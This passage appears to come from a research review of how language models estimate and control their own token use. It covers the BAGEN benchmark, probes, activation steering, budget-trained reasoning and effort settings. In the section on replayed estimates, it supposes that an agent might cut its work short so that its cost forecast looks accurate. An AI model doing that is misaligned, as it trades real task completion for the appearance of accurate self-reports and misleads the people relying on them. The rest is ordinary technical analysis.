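In the three environments with token budgets, the count includes only new text at each turn, not the rereading of earlier turns. The models therefore had an easier quantity to predict than in the study by Bai and colleagues.

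For runs that succeeded, Lin and colleagues score an interval from *L* to *H* against the true remaining cost *R*:

$$S=\begin{cases}\max\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{H-L}{R}\right) & \text{if } L\le R\le H\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose 1,000 tokens remain. The interval [800, 1200] contains 1,000 and is 400 tokens wide, so it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The interval [500, 900] is also 400 tokens wide but does not contain 1,000, so it scores 0. An answer of "impossible" also scores 0, since the run succeeded.

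BAGEN's rule treats all misses alike and gives no credit for an interval as wide as the remaining cost. Ouyang and colleagues use a more standard score, in which lower is better. For a 90 percent interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the interval misses. If the remaining cost is 1,000, the interval [800, 1200] scores 400 and [500, 900] scores 400 + 20 × 100 = 2,400. The wider interval [500, 1500] scores 1,000, which is better than the near miss, while BAGEN gives both of them 0.

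Because of this difference, even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities can score higher by giving intervals that often miss. Suppose the remaining cost is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens. Under BAGEN's rule, the interval [500, 1500] always contains the answer but scores only 0.09 on average, while [1000, 1500] misses half the time and averages 0.30. BAGEN prompts models to give an interval that is as tight as possible while still covering the true cost, but it doesn't specify how often the interval should do so. A hit rate of 50 percent therefore would not show that a model was overconfident.

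### Optimism and late alarms

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, followed by its hit rate. The hit rate is the percentage of estimated intervals that contained the true remaining cost, counting only successful runs.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9 / 30.3 | 75.8 / 23.1 | 56.2 / 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8 / 22.3 | 71.1 / 36.5 | 51.6 / 45.1 |
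| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8 / 23.2 | 53.9 / 20.7 | 39.1 / 8.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8 / 44.3 | 68.0 / 21.4 | 35.2 / 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 / 6.5 | 35.2 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 10.8 |

Warehouse has no success rate of its own, and hit rates there ranged from 17.3 to 50.2 percent. Hit rates are safer to compare than the published average scores, which can't all follow the formula above. Under that formula, an average score can't exceed the hit rate, but Gemini's average on Sokoban is 0.313 and its hit rate is 8.8 percent.

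Lin and colleagues conclude that doing a task well and estimating its cost well are separate abilities, citing a correlation of about 0.35. They give this figure for three different comparisons: success with hit rate, success with feasibility, and hit rate with feasibility. Feasibility here means how well a model predicts whether a run will succeed within the budget. Their published scores for the fifteen pairings in the table give 0.35 only for hit rate with feasibility. Success correlates at 0.44 with hit rate and 0.45 with feasibility.

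These higher figures depend on Qwen3-235B, which did poorly at both the tasks and the estimates. Without it, the correlations are −0.06 and −0.20. Among the four stronger models, there is no sign that those better at the tasks are also better at estimating, but twelve pairings are too few to prove that the two abilities are unrelated.

In all twenty pairings of model and environment, the models guessed too low more often than too high. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models were the closest to balanced. Within an environment, models that were worse at the task were more optimistic about finishing it.

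They were also slow to recognise failure. In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On Search-R1, where most runs lasted only a few turns, GPT-5.2, Sonnet and Gemini never correctly identified a failure.

Part of this delay comes from the way Lin and colleagues label the runs. If a run fails, they count "impossible" as the right answer at every turn, including early turns when the agent could still have succeeded. Suppose a model will solve 70 of 100 tasks but can't yet tell which ones. It does best to answer "feasible" every time, which makes it wrong on all 30 failures. The labeling explains less of the delay as the budget runs down, because a failing run should by then look different from a successful one.

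Later estimates were sometimes better and sometimes worse. Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban was 21.9 points higher over all turns than on the first turn alone, while Qwen's score on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

Ouyang and colleagues found that models make little use of the evidence available during a run. After each completed call, they asked the models to predict the remaining cost, this time including rereading. On the software repairs, the models' errors were only 2 to 13 percent smaller than those of the median guess. TokenCast's were 30 to 54 percent smaller, using evidence such as the size of the last call, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress. Before the run started, the models had matched the trained predictors. The models' ranges did improve, containing 77.0 percent of outcomes during the run, up from 52.7 percent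 before it.

### Stopping failed runs early

Even late alarms can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had stopped each recorded run the first time the model answered "impossible". This would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These totals combine environments with very different results.

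| Share of failed-run tokens saved (%) | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 90.9 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 45.2 | 74.3 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.4 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 85.4 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 29.1 | 41.9 | 28.2 |

The Warehouse runs explain how the policy can save so much even though models recognise failure so late. These runs have no natural point of failure, so the researchers created one by pairing half of the finished runs with cash targets or limits that the runs had not met. Some were so far out of reach that they could trigger an early alarm. Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. On SWE-bench, no model raised a false alarm, and Gemini and Sonnet would still have saved about half the tokens in their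 failed runs. This result is more encouraging for everyday use, but it rests on only 20 failed runs for each model.

The false-alarm rates, from 2.2 percent for Opus to 6.6 percent for GPT-5.2, are measured per estimate. A single false alarm ends a run, so runs with more estimates are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If GPT-5.2's errors were independent, a run that would otherwise succeed would have about a 50 percent chance of being stopped within ten estimates. The reported loss of success is much smaller, which suggests that the false alarms cluster in a few runs.

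The savings also leave out the tokens used to make the estimates. For each estimate, the model must reread the record and write an answer of up to 800 tokens. In a Sokoban puzzle with a budget of 2,500 tokens, a few such answers could use more tokens than the policy saves. An agent could use fewer tokens by making estimates less often, but it would then notice some failures later.

### Training better estimates

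Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on a simpler version of Sokoban. They first fine-tuned it on recorded runs with the correct answers, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the interval score. The test set contained equal numbers of possible and impossible cases.

Before fine-tuning, the model judged feasibility correctly 25.5 percent of the time. Fine-tuning alone raised this to about 90 percent. The researchers infer that the model already had the ability and needed only to learn how to express it. But random guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the original score probably reflects unusable answers as well as bad judgments. The improvement doesn't show how much of this ability the model had before it was trained on hundreds of labelled examples.

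Intervals were harder to learn. The untrained model's intervals contained the true cost in 10.5 percent of the possible cases, a measure called the hit rate. The best-known result came from a version fine-tuned on intervals that extended 30 percent either side of the correct answer. Reinforcement learning then raised its hit rate from 37.4 to 46.8 percent and cut the typical error of its midpoints from 53.9 to 28.2 percent. From another starting point, the same method lowered the hit rate from 52.6 to 13.2 percent. Without fine-tuning first, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time or to give answers in an invalid format.

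The 47 percent that the summary of *BAGEN* presents as a ceiling on coverage after training applies only to this model on Sokoban. The same model reached 56.7 percent on Search-R1 and 78.5 percent for spending in Warehouse, but 0 percent on SWE-bench, where only about half its answers were in a valid format. Even on Sokoban, fine-tuning on intervals that extended 1,000 tokens either side produced hit rates of 90 to 97 percent, although the midpoints were typically off by about 170 percent or more. A low hit rate after reinforcement learning is also partly by design, because the reward favours narrow intervals that sometimes miss.

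The skill transferred poorly, with models trained on one environment and tested on another keeping only 17 to 36 percent of their score. They seem to have learned how many tokens runs use in a particular environment, much as the accuracy forecasters in the previous section learned records of past results. Qwen2.5-7B may also have learned to estimate another model's token use rather than its own. Its training data used token counts recorded from an API, including hidden output, which suggests that another model may have produced the runs. Developers can also train models to state a budget before they begin and then keep to it, so that the models control their computation as well as predict it.

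### What replayed estimates show

BAGEN tests a model on a recording of its work rather than during the work. Lin and colleagues chose this design because estimating uses tokens, so asking for an estimate during a run would mix those tokens with the ones used for the task. Using a recording also prevents the estimate from changing the outcome. An agent that predicted it would need 500 more tokens might cut its work short to match, making its forecast look more accurate than it was.

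A replay is less artificial for a language model than it would be for a person. Someone reading a transcript of their work has lost the feelings and half-formed ideas they had at the time. A language model carries only the text from one call to the next, so showing it the same text puts it in nearly the same state. If its activations, the internal values it computes as it reads, held information about the remaining length, that information should be present in the replay too. The state may differ more if the model used hidden reasoning that the recording leaves out.

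The larger difference is that after every turn the researchers ask the model how much work remains, offer "impossible" as an answer and list the tokens used so far. An agent at work usually has no such list unless its software provides one, and nobody asks it the question. A good estimate in the replay therefore shows that the model can estimate the remaining work when asked, but not that it would do so unprompted during a repair. A failure is more informative, because a model that doesn't recognise a hopeless run even with the question and the token counts in its prompt is unlikely to recognise one without them.

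The token counts also make it possible to do well by simple arithmetic. Lin and colleagues checked for this in Warehouse with a formula that assumes the average cost per turn will stay the same:

$$\hat R_k=\frac{C_k}{k}\,T-C_k$$

Here *C_k* is the cost after *k* turns and *T* is the total number of turns. If a business has spent $300,000 after 3 of 12 turns, the formula predicts that it will spend another $900,000. The models often predicted spending no better than the formula did, but they usually predicted storage use better, especially early in a run, so they sometimes used information beyond the running totals. The researchers did not test whether another model could make equally good estimates from the same recording, which would show whether the models' estimates depend at all on self-knowledge. They also leave estimates made during a live run to future work.

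## What internal activations reveal about effort and length

A model's activations might contain useful information about how likely it is to succeed, or how much computation it will need, that its stated forecasts leave out. Researchers examine the activations to find this information. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, has 28 layers, each of which produces 1,536 numbers per token. The activations at the end of the prompt matter most for planning, because by then the model has processed the whole question but has not started writing.

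A linear probe is a formula that estimates some quantity from the activations:

$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Researchers run the model on many problems, record *h* and the true value of the quantity, such as answer length, and choose the *w* and *b* that fit best. Then they test the formula on new problems. They keep the probe simple because a more complex one might itself compute the quantity from raw features of the question.

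A successful probe shows that someone with access to a model's activations can extract certain information from them. It doesn't show that the model can report that information or uses it to decide how much to write. Similarly, a thermometer on a laptop's case can indicate how hard the processor is working, even if no program on the laptop reads the case's temperature. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

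All of this requires access to a model's internals, so the studies use open-weight models, most of them far smaller than the leading ones.

### The chance of success

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a problem. One dataset has about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary school students, each with a difficulty score calculated from the students' results. They could therefore compare what is hard for people with what is hard for the model. They estimated each model's success rate on a problem by sampling 50 answers from the smaller models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high reasoning effort settings.

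The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual values. The word-based predictor uses only the words in the question.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
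| Model's success rate, words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes outperformed the word-based predictor in every case, but they predicted how difficult problems are for humans much better than how often the model solves them. Their predictions of the model's success were also less accurate at higher effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the signal harder to extract. Some of the decline may come from the measurement. Five attempts per problem allow only six possible success rates, and at high effort the model probably solves many problems every time, which leaves less variation to predict. The word-based predictor also got worse, which is consistent with this explanation.

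The researchers also used probes to predict whether the most common of five answers would be correct, on three other sets of mathematics problems. As effort rose from low to high, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy increased from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that the activations still contained much of the information but a linear probe couldn't extract it. The linear probe therefore predicted less well at high effort, where a planner could save the most tokens by using a forecast.

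It's unclear how much of the signal is specific to the model. On the AMC problems, the probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty scores did at every effort setting, so they had picked up more than how hard the problems are for people. On programming tasks, however, the word-based predictor did slightly better than the probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.81. Like the classifiers Ashuach and colleagues tested on mathematics, a probe may mostly detect which questions are hard for language models in general.

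Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the length of a model's reasoning follows human difficulty rather than the model's own risk of failure. If so, a model would use more tokens on problems because they look hard, even when it could solve them easily. GPT-OSS-20B did write more on problems that students found hard. But it also wrote more on problems it was less likely to solve, as one would expect if length followed its own risk of failure. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare problems that are equally hard for people but differ in how hard they are for the model.

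A model's activations may be more informative once it starts reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would correctly answer grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Activations from the first steps gave an average AUROC of about 0.63, and those from the last steps gave up to 0.87, but stopping that late would save few tokens. More encouragingly, *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a signal within the first few reasoning tokens that remained after controlling for problem difficulty.

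### The remaining length

Activations also carry information about how long an answer will be. In *When Will the Tokens End?*, Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025) predicted the number of tokens remaining in Llama-3-8B's answers, using a neural network that combined activations from several layers. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear probe is enough to predict remaining length. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on up to seven datasets, including GSM8K.

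For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a probe reading activations at the end of the prompt predicted the answer's length with an average error of 42 tokens. Always guessing the median length had an average error of 59 tokens, and a predictor that used the question's words and length had an error of about 50. Chance variation in the length of answers to the same question limits how accurate these predictions can be. Across ten sampled answers per question, each answer differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens on average. If that is treated as the lowest achievable error, the probe achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement over guessing the median.

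A second probe estimated the remaining length at every token. Merzouk and colleagues compared it with a countdown, which takes the forecast made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. On the same problems, the probe missed by 37 tokens and the countdown by 44. The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, and in five it lost by more than one token. The activations therefore often contain an updated estimate, though it is not always more accurate than the countdown.

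In the most suggestive result, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which it did 55 times in its GSM8K answers. At comparable positions without the word, the estimate fell by 0.7 tokens. This looks like the model revising its forecast after noticing a mistake, but the probe may simply have learned that "Wait" tends to come before more text. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule this out.

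These were short answers. The researchers cut generation off at 1,024 tokens and discarded every answer that reached the limit, which removed about a third of Llama's answers on the dataset with the longest reasoning. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used probes to estimate which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached, and found that the signal weakened on longer traces. This is a serious limitation because forecasts are most valuable for long answers. The probes' success on short answers doesn't conflict with the poor stated estimates of token use in the previous section, which concerned software repairs using up to millions of tokens.

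### How much reasoning a question needs

A model can write many more tokens than it needs, since it may keep checking an answer it already has. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) measured the number needed directly in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B attempt each GSM8K question 100 times and forced it to answer after every 16 tokens of reasoning, up to 256. The share of correct answers at each point shows how the chance of success grows with the budget.

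They then trained small neural networks to predict this curve from the activations for the question alone. Networks using the middle layers did best, with a correlation of up to 0.742. A copy of the model fine-tuned to predict the curve from the question's text reached a correlation of 0.444.

A separate program used the predictions to divide a budget among the questions. It gave each question 16 tokens, then repeatedly gave the next 16 to the question with the largest predicted gain. If 16 more tokens would raise the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent on one question and from 70 to 75 percent on another, the first question would get them. This rule has the same weakness as the one-step method in rational metareasoning. If a question needs another 64 tokens before its chance of success improves, the next 16 show no gain, so the program may never give it more tokens.

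Predictive Scheduling gained up to 7.9 percentage points over an equal split of the same number of tokens. The version using activations beat the equal split only on small budgets, averaging 16 to 96 tokens per question, and fell behind somewhere between 96 and 128. With more tokens available, an equal split gives most questions enough, so a wrong prediction that takes tokens away from a question does more harm.

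This is evidence that acting on predictions can improve results under a budget, but an outside program made the decisions, not the model. An outside program also made the decisions in the routing system that Lugoloobi and colleagues built from their probes. That system matched the best single configuration on a set of math problems at about 70 percent lower cost.

### Whether models can report their activations

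Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. The researchers chose a direction in a model's activations, such as the one that best separates moral from immoral behaviour. They showed the model up to 256 sentences, each with a label of 0 or 1 for how its own activations on that sentence fell along the direction. They then set three tasks:

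- **Reporting:** predict the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** write a sentence that produces a given label.
- **Implicit control:** shift the activations towards a given label while processing a sentence that the researchers chose.

Llama and Qwen models could do all three to some extent. They did best on the moral direction and worse on directions with no clear meaning, especially those along which activations vary little. Even the best reports fell well short of what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Control was much weaker when the researchers chose the sentence.

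These results have a simpler explanation, which is that the model follows a pattern in the text. If every sentence with label 1 describes a kind act, the model can use that pattern to label the next sentence or write a suitable one. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, therefore require privileged access, meaning the model can access the quantity through its internal state but an observer who sees only the text can't reliably recover it. They had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score without knowing what it measured. Only 45 of 120 tests showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction, and all the effects were smaller than half a standard deviation. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, also fixed the sentence and found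 no control in seven of ten models and a very small effect in the other three.

The evidence that models can report on their internal states is somewhat better. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal state while keeping the text the same. The model's reports about that state changed, which would not have happened if it had relied only on the text.

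These studies make it plausible that a model could report an internal signal for effort, length or the chance of success, but none of them tested a direction for any of these. One test would be to shift the activations along a length probe's direction before the model answers, then ask how many tokens it expects to write. If the forecast moved with the shift, it would depend on the signal.

### What happens when researchers change the signal

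A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving *h* along it raises the probe's estimate. In activation steering, researchers add a push in that direction while the model is writing:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it. If the output changes, activity along this direction can affect the model's behaviour.

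In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call computational effort allocation. They trained a probe to distinguish prompts with instructions to answer immediately from prompts with instructions to take time. Steering Qwen3-30B along the resulting direction shortened its output by 28 percent, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81 to 88 percent. The gain in accuracy may amount to only one question, since these percentages match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 16, the number of questions used in a related experiment.

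A larger problem is that the probe may detect only the instruction to be brief or thorough, and not how much effort the model has judged a problem to need. In Qwen3-30B, the probe was already perfectly accurate after the first layer, which fits this reading. Li and colleagues argue that it detects something more general because it also worked on a new set of factual questions. But they added the same kinds of instruction to those questions, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have worked on them too.

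The study also shows that a model may not use information that a probe can decode from its activations. Another probe could distinguish almost perfectly between prompts asking for an explanation for an expert and prompts asking for one for a small child, but steering along that probe's direction alone had almost no effect on the output.

Other researchers have steered signals taken from the model's own reasoning:

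- Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, shifted a signal for how far the model had progressed. In some cases the model reached the same correct answer with as little as a sixth of the tokens.
- Merzouk and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B along their remaining-length direction. The average answer went from 227 tokens to 155 with a push one way and 283 with a push the other way. They did not measure accuracy.
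- Sun and colleagues steered activations towards or away from a region associated with finishing, which shortened or lengthened the reasoning.
- *ThinkEdit* (2025) and *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) also describe directions that shift reasoning length both ways. In the second, accuracy improved as the reasoning got longer.

It is fairly well established that changing a model's activations can change the length of its reasoning, but this doesn't show that models use an estimate of length. Merzouk and colleagues make the same point about their own result. They also did not check whether a random change of the same strength would affect length. The effect depended on the layer: at layer 24 it was as intended, but at layer 8 a change meant to lengthen answers shortened them.

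Changes that involve no estimate can also affect length. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that reasoning on GSM8K is substantially longer when it begins with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First", even when researchers force the first word. A steering direction could similarly affect length by making the model wordier or more hesitant. Because a long answer may just be wordy, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* measures effort by how many layers a model goes through before it settles on each word.

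To show that a model uses its natural length signal, researchers would have to remove or replace the signal and see whether the model still wrote more on problems that needed more. For example, they could copy the signal from a problem with a long solution into one with a short solution. Even a positive result would be evidence about how long the model keeps writing, not how it plans. To test whether the model's choices depend on its predictions, researchers would have to change its estimate of success or cost, then let it choose which problems to attempt and how many tokens to spend on each. The experiments so far didn't offer the model that choice. They also provide little evidence about whether a model can keep to a set amount, because the researchers chose the strength of each intervention and gave the model no target.

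## Keeping to a chosen amount of computation

Even a model that perfectly predicts how much computation a task will take can't follow a plan unless it can keep its work to the planned length. Researchers test this ability separately by choosing the amount themselves, so the model doesn't have to predict it. They can state a number of tokens in the prompt, select an effort level such as low or high, or have software stop the reasoning at a limit. A model that writes less in response to a stated number or effort level is controlling its own length, but a software cutoff doesn't show that the model can do this.

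A model can also stay within a limit because it would have used less anyway, so compliance alone does not show that it can control its computation. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with reasoning limits of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn under the larger limit and 387 under the smaller one. Because it rarely came near either limit, the study treated the two settings as samples of the same model rather than as different amounts of reasoning.

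### Training a model to obey a number

The best-known method dates from early 2025, when Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to write a requested number of tokens. They took 40,000 mathematics problems and added an instruction to each, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward was

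$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,\lvert n-\ell\rvert$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the requested number of tokens, *ℓ* is the number the model wrote, and *α* was 0.0003. A correct answer of the requested length scores 1, and one that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short scores 0.7. If the prompt asks for 3,000 tokens on a problem that the model can solve in 500, a correct answer that stops at 500 scores only 0.25, so the model learns to write more tokens than the problem needs.

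On mathematics problems, the average length came within about 3 percent of the request. On other subjects it was off by 20 to 40 percent, mostly when the prompt asked for long reasoning on questions that didn't need it. These figures compare the average length of all answers with the request, so answers that are too long offset answers that are too short. If half the answers to a request for 1,000 tokens had 500 tokens and the other half had 1,500, the error would be zero. The 3 percent is therefore not the typical error on a single problem, although Aggarwal and Welleck's plots show that individual answers were usually close to the request too.

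For users who want a limit instead of an exact length, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a version called L1-Max. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns a reward of 0.5, a shorter one earns more and a longer one earns less. The limit is soft, because a correct answer slightly over it still earns more than a wrong answer within it. L1-Max used fewer tokens on easier problems and often matched or beat the exact version with as little as half the tokens. A limit is closer to what a planner needs than an exact length, because tokens that one problem doesn't use can go to another. The Korean company Naver later used both versions' rewards in a commercial model, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

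### Reminders of the remaining budget

A model trained this way has to keep track of how much it has written. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *BudgetThinker* that stating the budget once in the prompt isn't enough, so they had software insert reminders while the model was writing. The software divides the budget into eighths and, at each boundary, adds a special token showing what fraction remains. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model sees a reminder every 250 tokens.

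Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned two small models on worked solutions that contained these reminders, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to the budget. An answer 25 percent over the budget loses all of this reward, while one 25 percent under loses only about 6 percent. They lowered the budget in stages from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. On 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model finished 47.0 percent of its answers within a 2,000-token budget after the first stage and 86.8 percent after the last.

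Part of that improvement may have come from a general habit of writing less. The share also rose, from 85.6 to 98.6 percent, with a budget of 10,000 tokens, which the reinforcement learning never used. Wen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the budget the model used when it finished in time. It used a larger part than ThinkPrune, a model trained to reason briefly without reminders, which suggests that it responded to the number in its prompt.

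A version without the reminders was also less accurate, and reminders at each eighth of the budget worked better than reminders every 50 or 250 tokens. The accuracy figures partly reflect the test program, which cut off any reasoning that reached the limit and asked for a final answer. The share of answers that ended on their own is therefore the better measure of the model's control.

As with the countdown in Anthropic's task budgets, the software does the counting and the model only has to pace itself.

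### When software does the stopping

The simplest way to enforce a limit, known as budget forcing, is to end the reasoning when the tokens run out and make the model answer at once. This guarantees that the reasoning stays within the limit, but it can waste most of that reasoning. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested budget forcing on AMC competition problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

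| Method | Correct (%) | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 77.1 | 4,156 |
| Budget guidance | 69.9 | 1,528 |
| Budget forcing | 50.6 | 1,567 |
| No reasoning | 47.0 | – |

Unfinished reasoning often does little to improve a model's answers. With budget forcing, the model used more than 1,500 tokens per problem and did barely better than with no reasoning.

Li and colleagues' budget guidance limits the length of the reasoning more gently. A separate small network uses the model's activations to estimate, for every possible next token, the chance that the reasoning will end within the budget if that token comes next. Software then multiplies the model's probability for each token by that chance. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4 and "So" a probability of 0.3, but the network estimates a 20 percent chance of finishing within the budget after "Wait"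 and 80 percent after "So". The products are 0.08 and 0.24, which makes "So" three times as likely as "Wait". The software adjusts the probabilities only at the start of each paragraph, and doing so added 0.6 percent to the running time of a model with 7 billion parameters.

Budget guidance uses the length information in a model's activations, but a small network forecasts the length and software steers the model toward the budget. The model is not told that it has a budget. The method's better score shows that reasoning can fit into fewer tokens if it is guided from the beginning, which is also the main argument for training models to guide their own reasoning.

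### How developers make effort settings

Users of current models mostly choose an effort level. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six effort settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controls work in several providers' systems. In Claude Sonnet 5, for example, a user can turn reasoning off or choose a level that works together with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides when and how much to reason. According to Anthropic's documentation, which the paper cites, the effort level affects how much an agent plans and how many tools it calls, as well as the length of its reasoning.

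The same word covers quite different mechanisms. The table summarises what developers have disclosed, drawing mainly on the survey by Sun and colleagues.

| Model | What sets the amount | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | An effort keyword in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation | Training to follow the keyword |
| Qwen3 | A limit on reasoning tokens | Software interrupts the reasoning |
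| DeepSeek-V4 | One of three modes | Training with different length penalties and context windows |
| Kimi K3 | Low, high or max | Training that penalises runs over a token budget set for each problem |
| Inkling | A number on a continuous scale | Training with a cost per token |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its highest mode, Think Max, also inserts a special instruction at the start of the system prompt. Raschka explains that a system message specifies how much effort Inkling should spend. Its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, ran the published benchmarks at an effort of 0.99. By these descriptions, only Qwen3 relies on software to cut it off at its budget, while the other four models learned to respond to the setting.

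DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, gives the most complete recipe. The system prompt states an effort value *b* from 1 to 100, and during training the reward for each answer includes a deduction for its length:

$$r_{\text{len}}=-\min\!\left\{C_{\max},\;k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right\},\qquad k(b)=k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here *ℓ* is the number of reasoning tokens, *L* is a reference length and *C*_max is the largest possible deduction. The coefficient *k(b)* determines how much each token lowers the reward. It starts at *k*₀ for the lowest effort used in training and falls as effort rises, at a rate set by *τ*. Unlike L1's reward, this one contains no target, so the model has to learn how many tokens are worth using at each effort level. In DeepSeek-AI's simplified analysis, the ideal model reasons until one more token would improve its chance of success by less than the deduction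 for that token. This is the stopping rule of rational metareasoning, with the user setting the deduction per token.

An effort level sets no target length, so the fair test is whether a higher level reliably produces more computation, and here it did. Raising effort from 25 to 100 made the average response 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on each of eight reasoning benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 67.1 to 76.3 percent. Effort levels of 60 to 80 achieved most of this improvement with less than half the tokens used at the maximum. In agent tasks, output also grew with each increase in effort in all six pairings of benchmark and harness, but the success rate sometimes levelled off or fell.

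A planner can't use such a setting on its own to spend exactly 1,000 tokens on one problem and 3,000 on another. It would also have to predict how many tokens each level uses on each problem, and models predict this poorly. Software could learn the average token use at each level from past runs, but the averages vary greatly between kinds of task. At an effort of 25, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote 4,600 tokens per answer on the AIME 2026 competition and 29,100 on MathArena Apex, a harder collection.

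### What higher effort costs on tasks that don't need it

Sun and colleagues measured what would have happened if a user had chosen a different effort level for the same task. They tested eight models: three sizes of GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models answered 30 AIME problems ten times each and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond four times each. They also worked as agents on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, attempting each task once at each effort level.

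To separate wasted computation from useful computation, the researchers looked at the tasks that a model solved at every effort level, since the lowest level was enough for these. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol cost 2.5 times as much at extra-high effort as at low, and Claude Sonnet 5 cost 3 times as much. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. For the most extreme combination of model and benchmark, the cost rose to 42 times that at the lowest effort level, but increases of two to five times were more typical of the GPT and Claude models.

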